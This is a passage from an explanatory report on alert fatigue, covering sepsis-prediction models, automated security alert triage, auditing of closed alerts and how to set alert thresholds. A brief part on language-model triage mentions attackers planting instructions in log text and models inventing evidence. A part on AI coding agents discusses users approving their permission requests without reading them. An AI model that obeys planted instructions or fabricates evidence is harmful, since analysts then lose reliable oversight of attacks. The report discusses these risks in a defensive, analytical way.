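Version 2 does seem to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. When the researchers tested it only on scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used for suspected sepsis), the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases it caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders. This is the biggest advance over version 1, because a true alert could change what happens to the patient. The study didn't measure whether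 alerts changed patient outcomes or how often clinicians responded to them.

Learned models don't always beat simpler tools. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared scores that predict general deterioration in 362,926 hospital visits. A learned model called eCART did best, but the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand, outperformed two other AI scores, including Epic's deterioration index.

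### Counting patients or counting predictions

The same model can look excellent or poor depending on what the researchers count. For example, a model might score a patient every 15 minutes for three days before she develops sepsis. Of its 288 scores, 40 exceed the alert threshold, including 8 of the 32 in the last eight hours. An encounter-level (or patient-level) evaluation counts her whole stay as one correct prediction. A prediction-level evaluation counts each score separately, based on whether sepsis followed within a set period. If that period is eight hours, the model has 8 true positives, 32 false positives and 24 misses.

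*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, applied both methods to version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals, where clinicians saw none of the model's scores. The study covered 31,951 hospitalisations and used a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests as a starting point. The AUROC fell from 0.86 at the patient level to 0.62 at the prediction level, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from about 6 to 24.

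Part of the gap arises because the patient-level method leaves out some of the model's mistakes. For septic patients, the researchers used only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so earlier false alarms in the same patients were not counted. Septic patients stayed for about a week, but patients without sepsis typically left after about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alert about them.

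But 0.62 probably understates the model's accuracy at a hospital that has tuned it. These three hospitals used the untuned version, whereas the four systems in the larger validation had prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. The preprint also calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the average excludes any accuracy the model gains by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

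In the preprint, silencing alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC to 0.53, hardly better than chance. This is probably because a patient who later develops sepsis often sets off a false alert early on, and the silencing then hides the true one. The larger validation also simulated eight hours of silencing and found far fewer alerts but still a low PPV. Silencing spares staff some repeated alerts, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

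Whether a hospital should count patients or alerts depends on what staff do when they receive an alert. Counting patients is reasonable if the first alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but it leaves out most of the work if every alert calls a nurse to the bedside. Alternatively, a hospital could run the model without showing staff its alerts, apply the silencing it plans to use, and count how many alerts each nurse and doctor would have received.

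### TREWS and its high response rate

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, is the best-known case of clinicians responding well to a sepsis model. It ran at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington between 2018 and 2020. The system showed an icon in the clinician's patient list instead of a pop-up. Clicking the icon opened a page that showed why the system had flagged the patient and asked whether the patient had sepsis. A nurse could check the patient first and pass the alert on. Before each hospital's launch, the developers met clinicians to explain the tool and recruited some of them to promote it.

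TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits. Doctors or other qualified clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

Clinicians responded to TREWS alerts even though most were wrong. By the developers' criteria, 8,033 of the flagged patients had sepsis, which gives a positive predictive value of 25%. Version 2 of Epic's model had about the same value in Oregon and at Emory. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, compared with 60% for Epic's model, but the TREWS figure counts any septic patient it flagged, while the Epic study counted only scores from before sepsis began.

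Clinicians also seem to have used their judgement when responding to alerts. They confirmed 71% of alerts on patients who met the criteria for sepsis and about 25% of the rest, a figure calculated from the published totals. The two rates would have been similar if clinicians had accepted or dismissed alerts by reflex. This comparison is slightly circular too, because confirming an alert leads to antibiotics and cultures, which help a patient meet the criteria.

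The developers looked for factors linked to prompt evaluation of alerts on septic patients. Emergency department staff and recent users of TREWS were each 22% more likely to evaluate an alert within three hours. Clinicians were also more likely to promptly evaluate alerts that came between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. or concerned patients over 70. The response was weaker after many recent alerts, which could reflect either overload or desensitisation. The link with recent use is also hard to interpret, because practice may have made clinicians more willing to use TREWS, or those who liked it may have used it more.

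Clinicians wrongly dismissed the alert for 712 (29%) of the 2,463 septic patients whom they evaluated promptly and who went on to have a long course of antibiotics. Wrong dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, and when patients lacked typical symptoms, were younger or were severely ill in other ways. A doctor might need the model to spot sepsis in a patient without typical symptoms, but an alert for such a patient also looks most like a mistake.

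### The mortality result for TREWS

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, review outcomes for 6,877 septic patients whom TREWS flagged before they had received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of about 19%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger reduction, 4.5 points, in patients whom the system had also marked as high risk.

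These figures compare patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed with patients whose alerts they didn't. They don't compare hospitals with and without TREWS, and the two groups of patients could have had different outcomes even if the alert were useless. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 septic patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while the other 500 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm 400 of the obvious cases and 200 of the confusing ones, and the alert changes nobody's treatment. Deaths would then be:

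- Confirmed: 40 + 40 = 80 of 600 patients, or 13.3%
- Not confirmed: 10 + 60 = 70 of 400 patients, or 17.5%

The confirmed patients do better by 4.2 percentage points, more than the real study found, and the alert has saved no one.

The researchers could adjust only for differences between patients that appeared in the records, so Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias. The pattern of dismissals suggests this bias is real, since clinicians more often wrongly dismissed alerts on severely ill patients and at night, when fewer staff may have been available. Some of the bias may be in the opposite direction, because they also wrongly dismissed more alerts on younger patients, who are less likely to die.

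The evidence that TREWS speeds up treatment is stronger, but it has the same weakness. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time from the alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other patients. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, so the alert can't account for the whole difference.

The people who evaluated TREWS also stood to gain from it. Johns Hopkins had licensed the system to Bayesian Health, a company in which the university owns shares. The company's founder, Suchi Saria, led the research and told Johns Hopkins Medicine that this was the first time AI had been used at the bedside "where we're seeing lives saved". These interests are a good reason to want an independent trial, though they don't make the results false.

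### Sending the alerts to nurses

Several hospitals have a nurse look at alerts before they reach a doctor. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network, in two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER can leave a patient unscored when the patient's data look unlike anything in its training data. Its alerts went to the nurse, who recorded a response and could notify the doctor.

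Taj and colleagues report that COMPOSER had an AUROC of about 0.94 and a PPV of 20%, and that each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. That is about 20 alerts a year, which few nurses would find exhausting even though about 16 of them are false.

After the hospitals introduced COMPOSER, sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted from the earlier period (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The study had no comparison hospital, and it began in January 2021, when the pandemic was changing both the patients and their care. The researchers allowed for trends over time, but another change made in the same months could still explain the result. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse said she would tell the doctor immediately. This is consistent with alerts working by making somebody act, though nurses may also have chosen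 that answer for the most obvious cases.

COMPOSER's developers have since tried to deal with the false alerts as well. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a version in which a language model reassesses patients whose scores are uncertain, using a list of 19 possible diagnoses that includes heart failure and other conditions that resemble sepsis.

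Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University Hospital, sends its alerts to dedicated nurses, who review them and contact the doctor. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. A dedicated nurse could probably manage that number, but an emergency doctor would have to fit them in between other patients.

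The model also ranks patients well outside Duke. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four other emergency departments and found AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96. But the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so someone would still need to sort through the model's false alerts.

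The largest example of this arrangement, Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, covers general deterioration and not only sepsis. It scores patients every hour, and nurses working remotely review the scores and call the hospital's rapid response team when necessary. Taj and colleagues report that it flagged about 8% of hospitalisations at the 19 hospitals where it was introduced. Among flagged patients, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals that had the programme than at those still waiting for it. This comparison is fairer than the one for TREWS because it includes every flagged patient, whether or not anybody responded. However, the hospitals weren't randomised, and the first to adopt the programme may have been better staffed.

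### Randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but few exist. Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2026 and found two randomised trials of machine-learning sepsis models. Both were in emergency departments and focused mainly on the speed of treatment. In the review, the claims that such models reduce sepsis deaths come only from the non-randomised studies of TREWS and COMPOSER.

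MetroHealth, in Cleveland, randomised 598 patients with sepsis to standard care or to care with Epic's model. In the model group, doctors saw a flag that didn't interrupt them, and the software messaged a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and had more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (24.1 compared with 22.5). In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic, which has an obvious interest in the model, credits the unobtrusive alerts and the cooperation between doctors and pharmacists. The trial used version 1 of the model, which suggests that accuracy isn't all that matters.

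A trial in Thailand tested the model more directly, because both groups had an alert. Emergency staff worked some shifts with a machine-learning alert on a shared display and others with an alert based on fixed rules. The machine-learning model ranked patients better than the standard scores, with an AUROC of 0.93. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68% received antibiotics within an hour under the machine-learning alert, compared with 60% under the rule-based one. But the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff knew which alert they were using, and the groups were unequal in size, so even this small gain is a little uncertain.

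The ward-screening trial by Arabi and colleagues based its alert on the quick SOFA score rather than a learned model. The score counts three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, all 45 wards began with the alert running but hidden from staff, and every two months staff on five more wards, in random order, began to see it. The alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

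Arabi and colleagues reported in 2024 that patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was visible. In a stepped-wedge trial, the visible alerts come later on average, so improvements in care over time could be mistaken for an effect of the alert unless the analysis corrects for them. This was a particular concern because some wards took COVID-19 patients during the study, as the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes. Even so, the trial provides stronger evidence about deaths for this cruder tool than exists for TREWS or COMPOSER.

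### Accuracy or workflow

TREWS succeeded even though three-quarters of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, so a low PPV is not enough on its own to make people ignore alerts. The number of alerts per person may matter more. The 1,965 clinicians who used TREWS entered about 14 evaluations each over a period of up to two years, and COMPOSER's nurses received about 20 alerts a year. By comparison, the primary care clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year.

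Accuracy still helps, partly because it keeps that number down. The Thai trial suggests that a better model can also speed up treatment a little, even where staff already have an alert. However a hospital organizes its nurses and pharmacists, they can't help a patient the model never flags unless someone notices the illness without it.

The evidence that workflow matters is that clinicians respond differently to the same model in different settings. With TREWS, the strongest predictors of a prompt evaluation were who received the alert and whether they had used the tool recently. Version 1 of Epic's model sped up treatment at MetroHealth, where it alerted a pharmacist as well as the doctor. In Houston, it interrupted doctors with pop-ups that often came too late. The Houston study didn't measure time to antibiotics, though, so we can't say that the pop-ups had no effect.

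*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) provides similar evidence. At two children's emergency departments, the model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. Its alert interrupted the nurse and prompted the team to meet briefly about the child. After the launch, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although the antibiotic result was borderline. Because this was a before-and-after study, other changes in care may have contributed.

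Some complaints about sepsis alerts have little to do with accuracy. Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital where a rule-based alert appeared whenever they opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 67 who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful in some way, 75% said the alert appeared for patients who clearly weren't septic, a problem a better model could reduce. But 69% said it appeared for patients already on treatment, and 51% said it came at the wrong moment. Only 14% of the invited trainees responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

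A more accurate model could make the complaint about alerts for patients already on treatment more common, because patients being treated for sepsis are the easiest to identify correctly. The trainees suggested a button for "patient already being treated", and nearly half of those who knew the alert were unaware that they could already suppress it by giving a reason. A hospital could add the button and tell staff about the existing option without changing the model.

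Nobody has cleanly compared using a better model with having a nurse review the alerts. A hospital group could do so by randomly assigning wards to a better model with the old pop-up, the old model with nurse review, both changes, or neither. Without such a trial, the best guess is that the effects of accuracy and workflow depend on each other. A nurse can review 14 flagged patients a day, but not 115 alerts from every ward, and a good model is one way to reduce the alerts to a manageable number.

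## Whether automated triage can relieve security analysts

Automated triage can probably take over much of the repetitive work in a security operations centre (SOC), but whether it can do so without hiding attacks is much less certain. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of automated alert screening and found that only nine used real SOC data or observed live operation. Even the low error rates in those studies are hard to use to estimate how many attacks would be missed.

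### How an alert moves through a SOC

Most security operations centers collect the alerts from their detectors in a security information and event management system (SIEM). The SIEM also gathers logs from other equipment and combines related signals using staff-written rules. For example, a rule might raise an alert only if a login from a new country is soon followed by a large download.

A first-tier analyst then decides whether to close the alert or escalate it. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of information that analysts look for: whether the alert is relevant to this network, any related alerts, how the affected machine has been behaving, and any evidence of an actual attack. Second-tier analysts depend on what the first tier writes down. Many SOCs have playbooks that list the steps for common alerts, but these are often out of date or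 too general, so much depends on what each analyst knows.

Incentives also affect what analysts do with an alert, largely independently of alert fatigue. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts at SOCs that serve outside customers may instead escalate many doubtful alerts, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine.

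### What analysts say about false alerts

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, but only six thought current detectors were inadequate at detecting attacks.

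The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey participant gave a matching figure of 1 real threat in 100 investigated alerts, but another said 50 in 200.

The interviews suggest that analysts use "false positive" both for detector errors, where no security-related event has occurred, and for benign triggers, where the alert is correct but the activity is harmless or tolerated. One interviewee's customers ran many outdated versions of Java, and the detector correctly reported every one. A filter that took each customer's policy into account could remove those alerts, but a more accurate detector wouldn't.

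Some alerts are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale triggered a database attack alert because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The detector matched the words it was designed to match, but the rule was poor.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed false positives are benign triggers. That is plausible, but they didn't count any alerts. The 99% estimate came from an analyst at one SOC, and the clearest statement that benign triggers were the majority came from an incident responder at another.

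From the interviews they derived five properties that an alert should have:

- Reliable: it depends on signs that remain valid, unlike internet addresses that attackers soon abandon.
- Explainable: it tells the analyst why the software raised it.
- Analytical: it helps the analyst ask and answer further questions.
- Contextual: it includes facts about the machine, the network and the business, such as a customer's working hours.
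- Transferable: the software behind it can adapt to each organisation.

These requirements are sensible and come from complaints, but the study did not test whether alerts that meet them led to better decisions.

Kokulu and colleagues (2019) also studied SOC staff, who, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, did not consider false positives a significant problem. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes the result in the same way. Kersten and colleagues, however, list high false-positive rates among the problems that Kokulu's team found, so the study is weak evidence for either side. Both accounts could be true of the same SOC, because analysts who can recognise a familiar benign trigger in seconds may not much mind receiving hundreds of them.

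Surveys by security companies give more dramatic numbers. Conklin and colleagues repeat figures from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day on average, couldn't deal with 67% of them, and said 83% were false positives. Vectra sells software meant to solve this problem, so it benefits from large numbers. The figures are also respondents' estimates and may count benign triggers as false positives. The two percentages don't fit together well, because teams that leave two-thirds of their alerts unexamined can't know what share of the total is false.

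### The Target breach

In 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. Writers on alert fatigue often use the breach as an example because Target's software detected the attack but staff didn't stop it.

*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2014) reconstructs the events from press reports and published technical analyses. The attackers entered the network on 12 November, apparently with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to send the card data out, and Target's FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts. Target's antivirus software flagged the same server around the same time. The attackers began sending the data out on 2 December, and their updates to the software set off more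 alerts. Target's security team didn't react to them, and it had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

There is reasonable evidence that true alerts arrived about two days before the data theft began and that nobody acted on them. The evidence that fatigue was the reason is much weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that one alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and says staff could have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alerts frequently. It doesn't say how often the system did so, how many alerts were false, or how busy the staff were. Without those facts, the cause could have been desensitisation, reasonable judgement, overload or mismanagement.

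Alahmadi and colleagues add that a team in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. If that is right, fatigue among first-tier analysts is a less likely explanation, because triage worked and the failure came afterwards. A better queue in Bangalore would not have helped, although automatic deletion might have. Most SOCs avoid such automatic responses because they expect responses to false alerts to disrupt the business.

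### The case for automating triage

The best argument for automated triage is that many security operations centers already leave most alerts unchecked. A filter may still be an improvement even if it sometimes hides an attack.

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, the participants who received over 100,000 alerts a day worked in SOCs with fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts each investigated 80 alerts a day, at six minutes per alert, they could check 1,600, or 1.6% of 100,000. Yang and colleagues measured that 0.01% of alerts in one large SOC were real. At that rate, 10 of the 100,000 alerts would be real, and analysts who chose alerts at random would find one about every six days.

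Now suppose a filter closes 90% of the harmless alerts and wrongly closes 2% of the real ones. About 10,000 alerts remain, including 9.8 real ones on average. The analysts can check 16% of these, so they find about 1.6 real alerts a day, ten times as many as before. Even if the filter closed half the real alerts, they would find five times as many as before.

This exaggerates the benefit, because analysts don't choose at random and a SIEM already merges many alerts before anyone sees them. The benefit also depends on a backlog. If the analysts could already check every alert properly, the filter would save time but could only lower the number of attacks they found, unless the saved time made them more accurate. The saved time might do so, since people in Layman and Roden's experiment took longer over each alert when more of the alerts were false.

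Axelsson's argument still applies after filtering. Only about 0.1% of the remaining alerts in this example are real, so an analyst must check about 1,000 to find one. The filter would have to close 99.9% of the harmless alerts to bring that number down to about ten.

### How automated triage works

Automated triage usually combines several methods. One is to group related alerts, so that an analyst reviews one incident instead of dozens of separate lines. The software links alerts that involve the same machine, user or program, or that follow one another in a plausible order, and then looks for clusters. DeepCASE, published by van Ede and colleagues in 2022, does this in four steps:

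1. For each event, a neural network learns which of the preceding events help to explain it.
2. The software groups sequences in which similar earlier events mattered.
3. An analyst examines each group and labels it.
4. The software applies that label to new sequences that match the group, and sends the rest to an analyst.

Matching alerts to labelled groups can save a lot of work when the same harmless activity happens every day. It helps much less at first, when there are no labelled groups. An attacker might also insert harmless-looking events to make an attack match the wrong group.

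Learned ranking puts the most important alerts at the top of the queue. Developers train a model on past alerts and the verdicts analysts gave them. Its inputs might include the detector's severity rating, the importance of the machine, the user's access rights, and matches with known attackers' addresses. The model scores each new alert, and analysts work down the list until they run out of time. Every alert stays on the list, but if analysts never reach the bottom half, they will miss an attack there just as they would if the software had closed the alert.

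A language model can also carry out part of the investigation. It reads the alert, searches the logs for what the user and machine did before, looks up suspicious addresses, and may run a suspicious file in an isolated environment. It then writes a summary and suggests a verdict, but it can invent evidence. Attackers can control some of the text that appears in logs, so they may be able to plant instructions that the model follows.

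The SOC sets a threshold for the model's confidence that an alert is harmless. The software automatically closes and logs alerts above that threshold and sends the others to a person. Ndichu and colleagues say that production systems typically aim to close fewer than 2% of real threats by mistake.

### Results so far

The table gives some of the results Ndichu and colleagues collected. L2DHF is a ranking system that learns when to defer to an analyst. The study by Singh and colleagues followed analysts who had access to the language model GPT-4.

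| System or study | Data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and colleagues (2021), learned screening | Alerts from one organisation's SOC | Found 99.6% of highly critical alerts, with a false positive rate of 0.001% |
| DeepCASE (2022), grouping | Real company data and synthetic data | Cut analysts' workload by 90.5% and underestimated the risk in under 0.001% of cases |
| L2DHF (2025), ranking | Two public network datasets, with simulated analysts | Improved accuracy on critical alerts by 13–16% on one and 60–67% on the other, and deferred 37% less often |
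| Singh and colleagues (2025), language model | Live use by 45 analysts in one SOC over 10 months | Analysts made 3,090 queries, mostly to understand commands or to write and edit text |

If 0.01% of cases are real attacks, as in the example above, DeepCASE's errors in 0.001% of all cases could mean that it misses one attack in ten. The share of real attacks that it misses would be more informative than its overall error rate.

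The newer results provide less evidence about missed attacks. L2DHF's developers used an unusual measure of accuracy and did not disclose the systems they compared it with, and its datasets contain network traffic rather than alerts from a SOC. Singh and colleagues observed real work, but they recorded how analysts used the model, not whether its answers were right. Ndichu and colleagues also examined benchmarks for language models in security and found none that directly measured how accurately the models triage real alerts.

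The nine studies with real data are weaker evidence than they first appear, because only six tested software that screens alerts, and four of those six share authors with the survey. Of the other three, one only measured the alerts in a SOC, and two studied analysts using language-model assistants. The survey discloses the shared authorship, which doesn't make the results wrong, but only two tests of screening software came from outside the group.

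Most of the other 78 studies used public benchmarks, and the rest used simulations or very limited data. By the survey's classification, which counts DeepCASE as a filter, none of the 30 studies of grouping and reconstructing attacks had been tested in live operation or on real SOC alerts. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment. Such testing matters because a model can learn facts about one network, such as that a certain machine is a harmless scanner, that are useless or dangerous in another.

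### Finding attacks that the software closed

When software wrongly closes a true alert, the mistake is harder to notice than a false alert that wastes an analyst's time. Nobody notices it until the attack does damage, and perhaps not even then. Meanwhile, the security operations center's figures may look better because the queue is shorter and a larger share of the remaining alerts is real.

The obvious remedy is to have analysts review a random sample of the closed alerts. Conklin and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, a similar system for submarine crews. It would record everything the software handled alone and regularly make a person review some of it.

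Random sampling works well for finding common mistakes but badly for rare ones. If a software update caused 5% of closures to be wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of the mistakes. The filter in the earlier example, however, closes about 90,000 alerts a day and makes one serious mistake every five days, or one in 450,000 closures. A SOC that reviewed 300 closures a day would find one of these mistakes about every four years.

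A clean sample can therefore be falsely reassuring. If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n closures, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%, which would still allow 900 wrong closures a day, far more than the ten real alerts the SOC in the example gets each day.

A SOC can learn more from the same effort by reviewing a larger share of the closures where the model was barely confident enough to close the alert, the type of alert was new, or an important server was involved. To estimate the total number of errors, it would multiply the error rate in each group's sample by the number of closures in that group, then add the results. Two errors in a sample of 100 from a group of 1,000 closures would suggest about 20 errors in the whole group.

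The best way to measure missed attacks is to have testers simulate attacks that set off alerts, then count how many of those alerts the software closes. If it closes none of 150, the SOC can be 95% confident that it closes fewer than about 2% of alerts from attacks like these. Real attackers may behave differently, particularly if they know which kinds of alerts the software closes, so the SOC should also review closed alerts after every confirmed breach to see whether they included an early sign of it.

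### Whether analysts' verdicts are good enough to learn from

Both training and auditing depend on analysts' verdicts. Moosmann and colleagues tested how good these verdicts are by giving 12 analysts six real cases from their own SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alert and explain why. They had their usual tools and were unlikely to remember the cases, which were old.

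The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, involving traffic from software developers, 11 analysts correctly called the alert false, but only one could properly explain why. Many complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the equipment database. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations.

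The analysts' 83% score is less impressive than it looks, because four of the six cases were false alerts and calling every alert false would have scored 67%. Of the 24 decisions on the two real threats, 4 were wrong and 1 was missing. A model trained on verdicts like these would learn to label some real attacks as harmless. The correct answers are also in some doubt, since the paper classifies one case as a false positive but a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 54 of 72, or 75%.

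A model can still learn from a correct verdict in training, even if the explanation is poor. But poor explanations make errors harder to catch, because a colleague who reads "this looks normal" has nothing to check. The experiment was small, and it was also rushed, so analysts may do better with more time.

A SOC could ask several analysts to label the same alert. If three analysts were each right 83% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice because analysts tend to struggle with the same difficult cases.

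A security operations centre (SOC) could also improve the way its analysts work. Kersten and colleagues ran an experiment in which ten first-tier analysts each assessed 80 alerts. Those who followed a set four-stage process were 2.5 times more likely to make an accurate assessment than those who worked as usual. The results may have favoured the process, because a second-tier analyst at the SOC defined the correct answers and an analyst of that tier had also helped to design the process. Still, such a process is much cheaper than a new model, and it would provide better verdicts for training any later model.

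### Approving verdicts without reading them

A SOC might try to avoid wrong closures by having an analyst confirm each of the software's verdicts, but this only works if the analyst examines the evidence. After hundreds of correct verdicts, an analyst may start to approve them by habit, for much the same reasons that people dismiss alerts. Conklin and colleagues warn that their own proposal, which handles more alerts automatically when the crew is busy, could teach the crew to approve whatever the software decides.

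Measures of speed can make AI triage look successful when analysts are skipping verification. Ndichu and colleagues suggest dividing the time an investigation takes by hand by the time it takes with AI, including time spent waiting for the answer, verifying it, switching between tools and finishing the remaining work. Suppose an investigation takes six minutes by hand. With AI, the analyst spends four minutes verifying the answer and three on everything else, so the investigation takes a minute longer. Skipping verification would make it twice as fast as working by hand.

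In a trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, 149 novice analysts worked about 26% faster with it and were 7% more accurate. Microsoft ran the trial itself, and it was not blinded. The averages also don't show what analysts did when the assistant was wrong. To find out, a security operations center could mix deliberately wrong verdicts into a training exercise and count how many the analysts approve.

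### Approving the actions of AI coding agents

People who use AI coding agents, which write and run software, face a similar problem when the agent asks for permission to run a command or change a file. The share of these requests that users approve is as hard to interpret as an override rate. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who reads every request and judges it correctly approves 99% of them and stops all ten harmful actions. A user who approves everything without reading has a nearly identical approval rate of 100% but stops none of them. The share of harmful requests that users refuse would be a more useful figure, and a developer could measure it by adding realistic but harmless test requests that a careful user should reject.

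## Where to set the alert threshold

The best threshold depends on how the benefit of catching an event compares with the harm of a false alert, and on how many alerts staff will answer. Decision theory gives a simple rule for weighing the benefit against the harm, but it assumes that people respond equally well at every threshold. If they don't, a threshold that flags more events can result in staff acting on fewer of them.

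Suppose a hospital monitors 10,000 patients, of whom 200 will deteriorate, and can choose between two thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 85% | 95% |
| True alerts | 160 | 120 |
| False alerts | 1,470 | 490 |
| Missed events | 40 | 80 |
| PPV | 9.8% | 19.7% |

Choosing the low threshold adds 40 true alerts and 980 false ones.

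### Three positions

People who want high sensitivity argue that a miss can be fatal, while a false alert takes only a few minutes to check. At six minutes a check, the extra 1,020 alerts would take 102 hours, or about two and a half hours for each extra patient found. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* describes a similar choice on a 24-bed ward for older patients. A rule that also raised an alarm for any single very abnormal vital sign would catch about one more event every ten days, but it would add about 14 alarms, 13 of them false. The researchers preferred the rule without this addition. But 14 checks of six minutes take less than an hour and a half, which many doctors would gladly spend to catch one more deterioration.

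People who want a high positive predictive value (PPV) argue that an alert is useless if nobody responds to it, so they would rather send fewer alerts that staff take seriously. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes this approach in emergency departments looking for patients to join a trial. Few staff were available to review alerts, so the researchers favoured PPV over sensitivity. They used separate rules to find patients the model missed, such as one for patients who had received the overdose-reversal drug naloxone before arrival. A high threshold is easier to defend when there is a second route like this, although any alerts it generates add to the alert burden.

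The third position starts from how much time staff have. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for an intensive care model that looks for mismatches between clinical notes and vital signs, recommends that developers agree on an alert budget with the clinical team before they train the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit that scores each patient six times a day produces 120 daily scores. If 5% of them set off an alert, staff receive six alerts a day. If staff will tolerate only two, the alert rate can't exceed 1.7%. The unit might also require a PPV of at least 33%, so that at least one alert in three is useful.

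Agreeing on the alert budget first stops developers from choosing whichever threshold makes the finished model look best. But a model could stay within a budget of two alerts a day and still miss nearly every event, so the unit also needs to decide how many misses it will accept.

### The cost-based rule

Let p be the probability that a case contains the event, B the net benefit of a true alert, and c the net cost of a false one. An alert then brings an average benefit of p × B and an average cost of (1 − p) × c. It is worth raising if

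p × B > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + B)

If the benefit of a true alert equals the harm of 49 false ones, the system should alert whenever the probability that the alert is true is above 1/50, or 2%. A person deciding whether to check an alert makes the same calculation, except that B here is the benefit minus the burden of checking.

Signal detection theory reaches the same rule from the evidence in a score. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common it is among cases with the event than among cases without it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the event after seeing the score are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The system should therefore alert if

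likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (c / B)

In the example, 20% of the patients who deteriorate and 10% of the others have scores between the two thresholds, so the likelihood ratio for that band is 2. At a 2% base rate, the first factor on the right is 49. The low threshold is better only if 49 × c / B is less than 2, so the benefit of a true alert must exceed the harm of 24.5 false ones. The alert counts give the same ratio, since the low threshold adds 980 false alerts and 40 true ones.

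The rule applies to the least likely cases that set off an alert, while the PPV is an average over all of them. Only 3.9% of the alerts added by the low threshold are true, but a hospital that wanted at least 5% of alerts to be true might still accept that threshold because its overall PPV is 9.8%.

The gap can be large in practice. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, ran a model on past records from a children's intensive care unit with about 100 beds. They counted how many alerts it would have raised at different thresholds. The last two columns below are rough estimates from their published averages:

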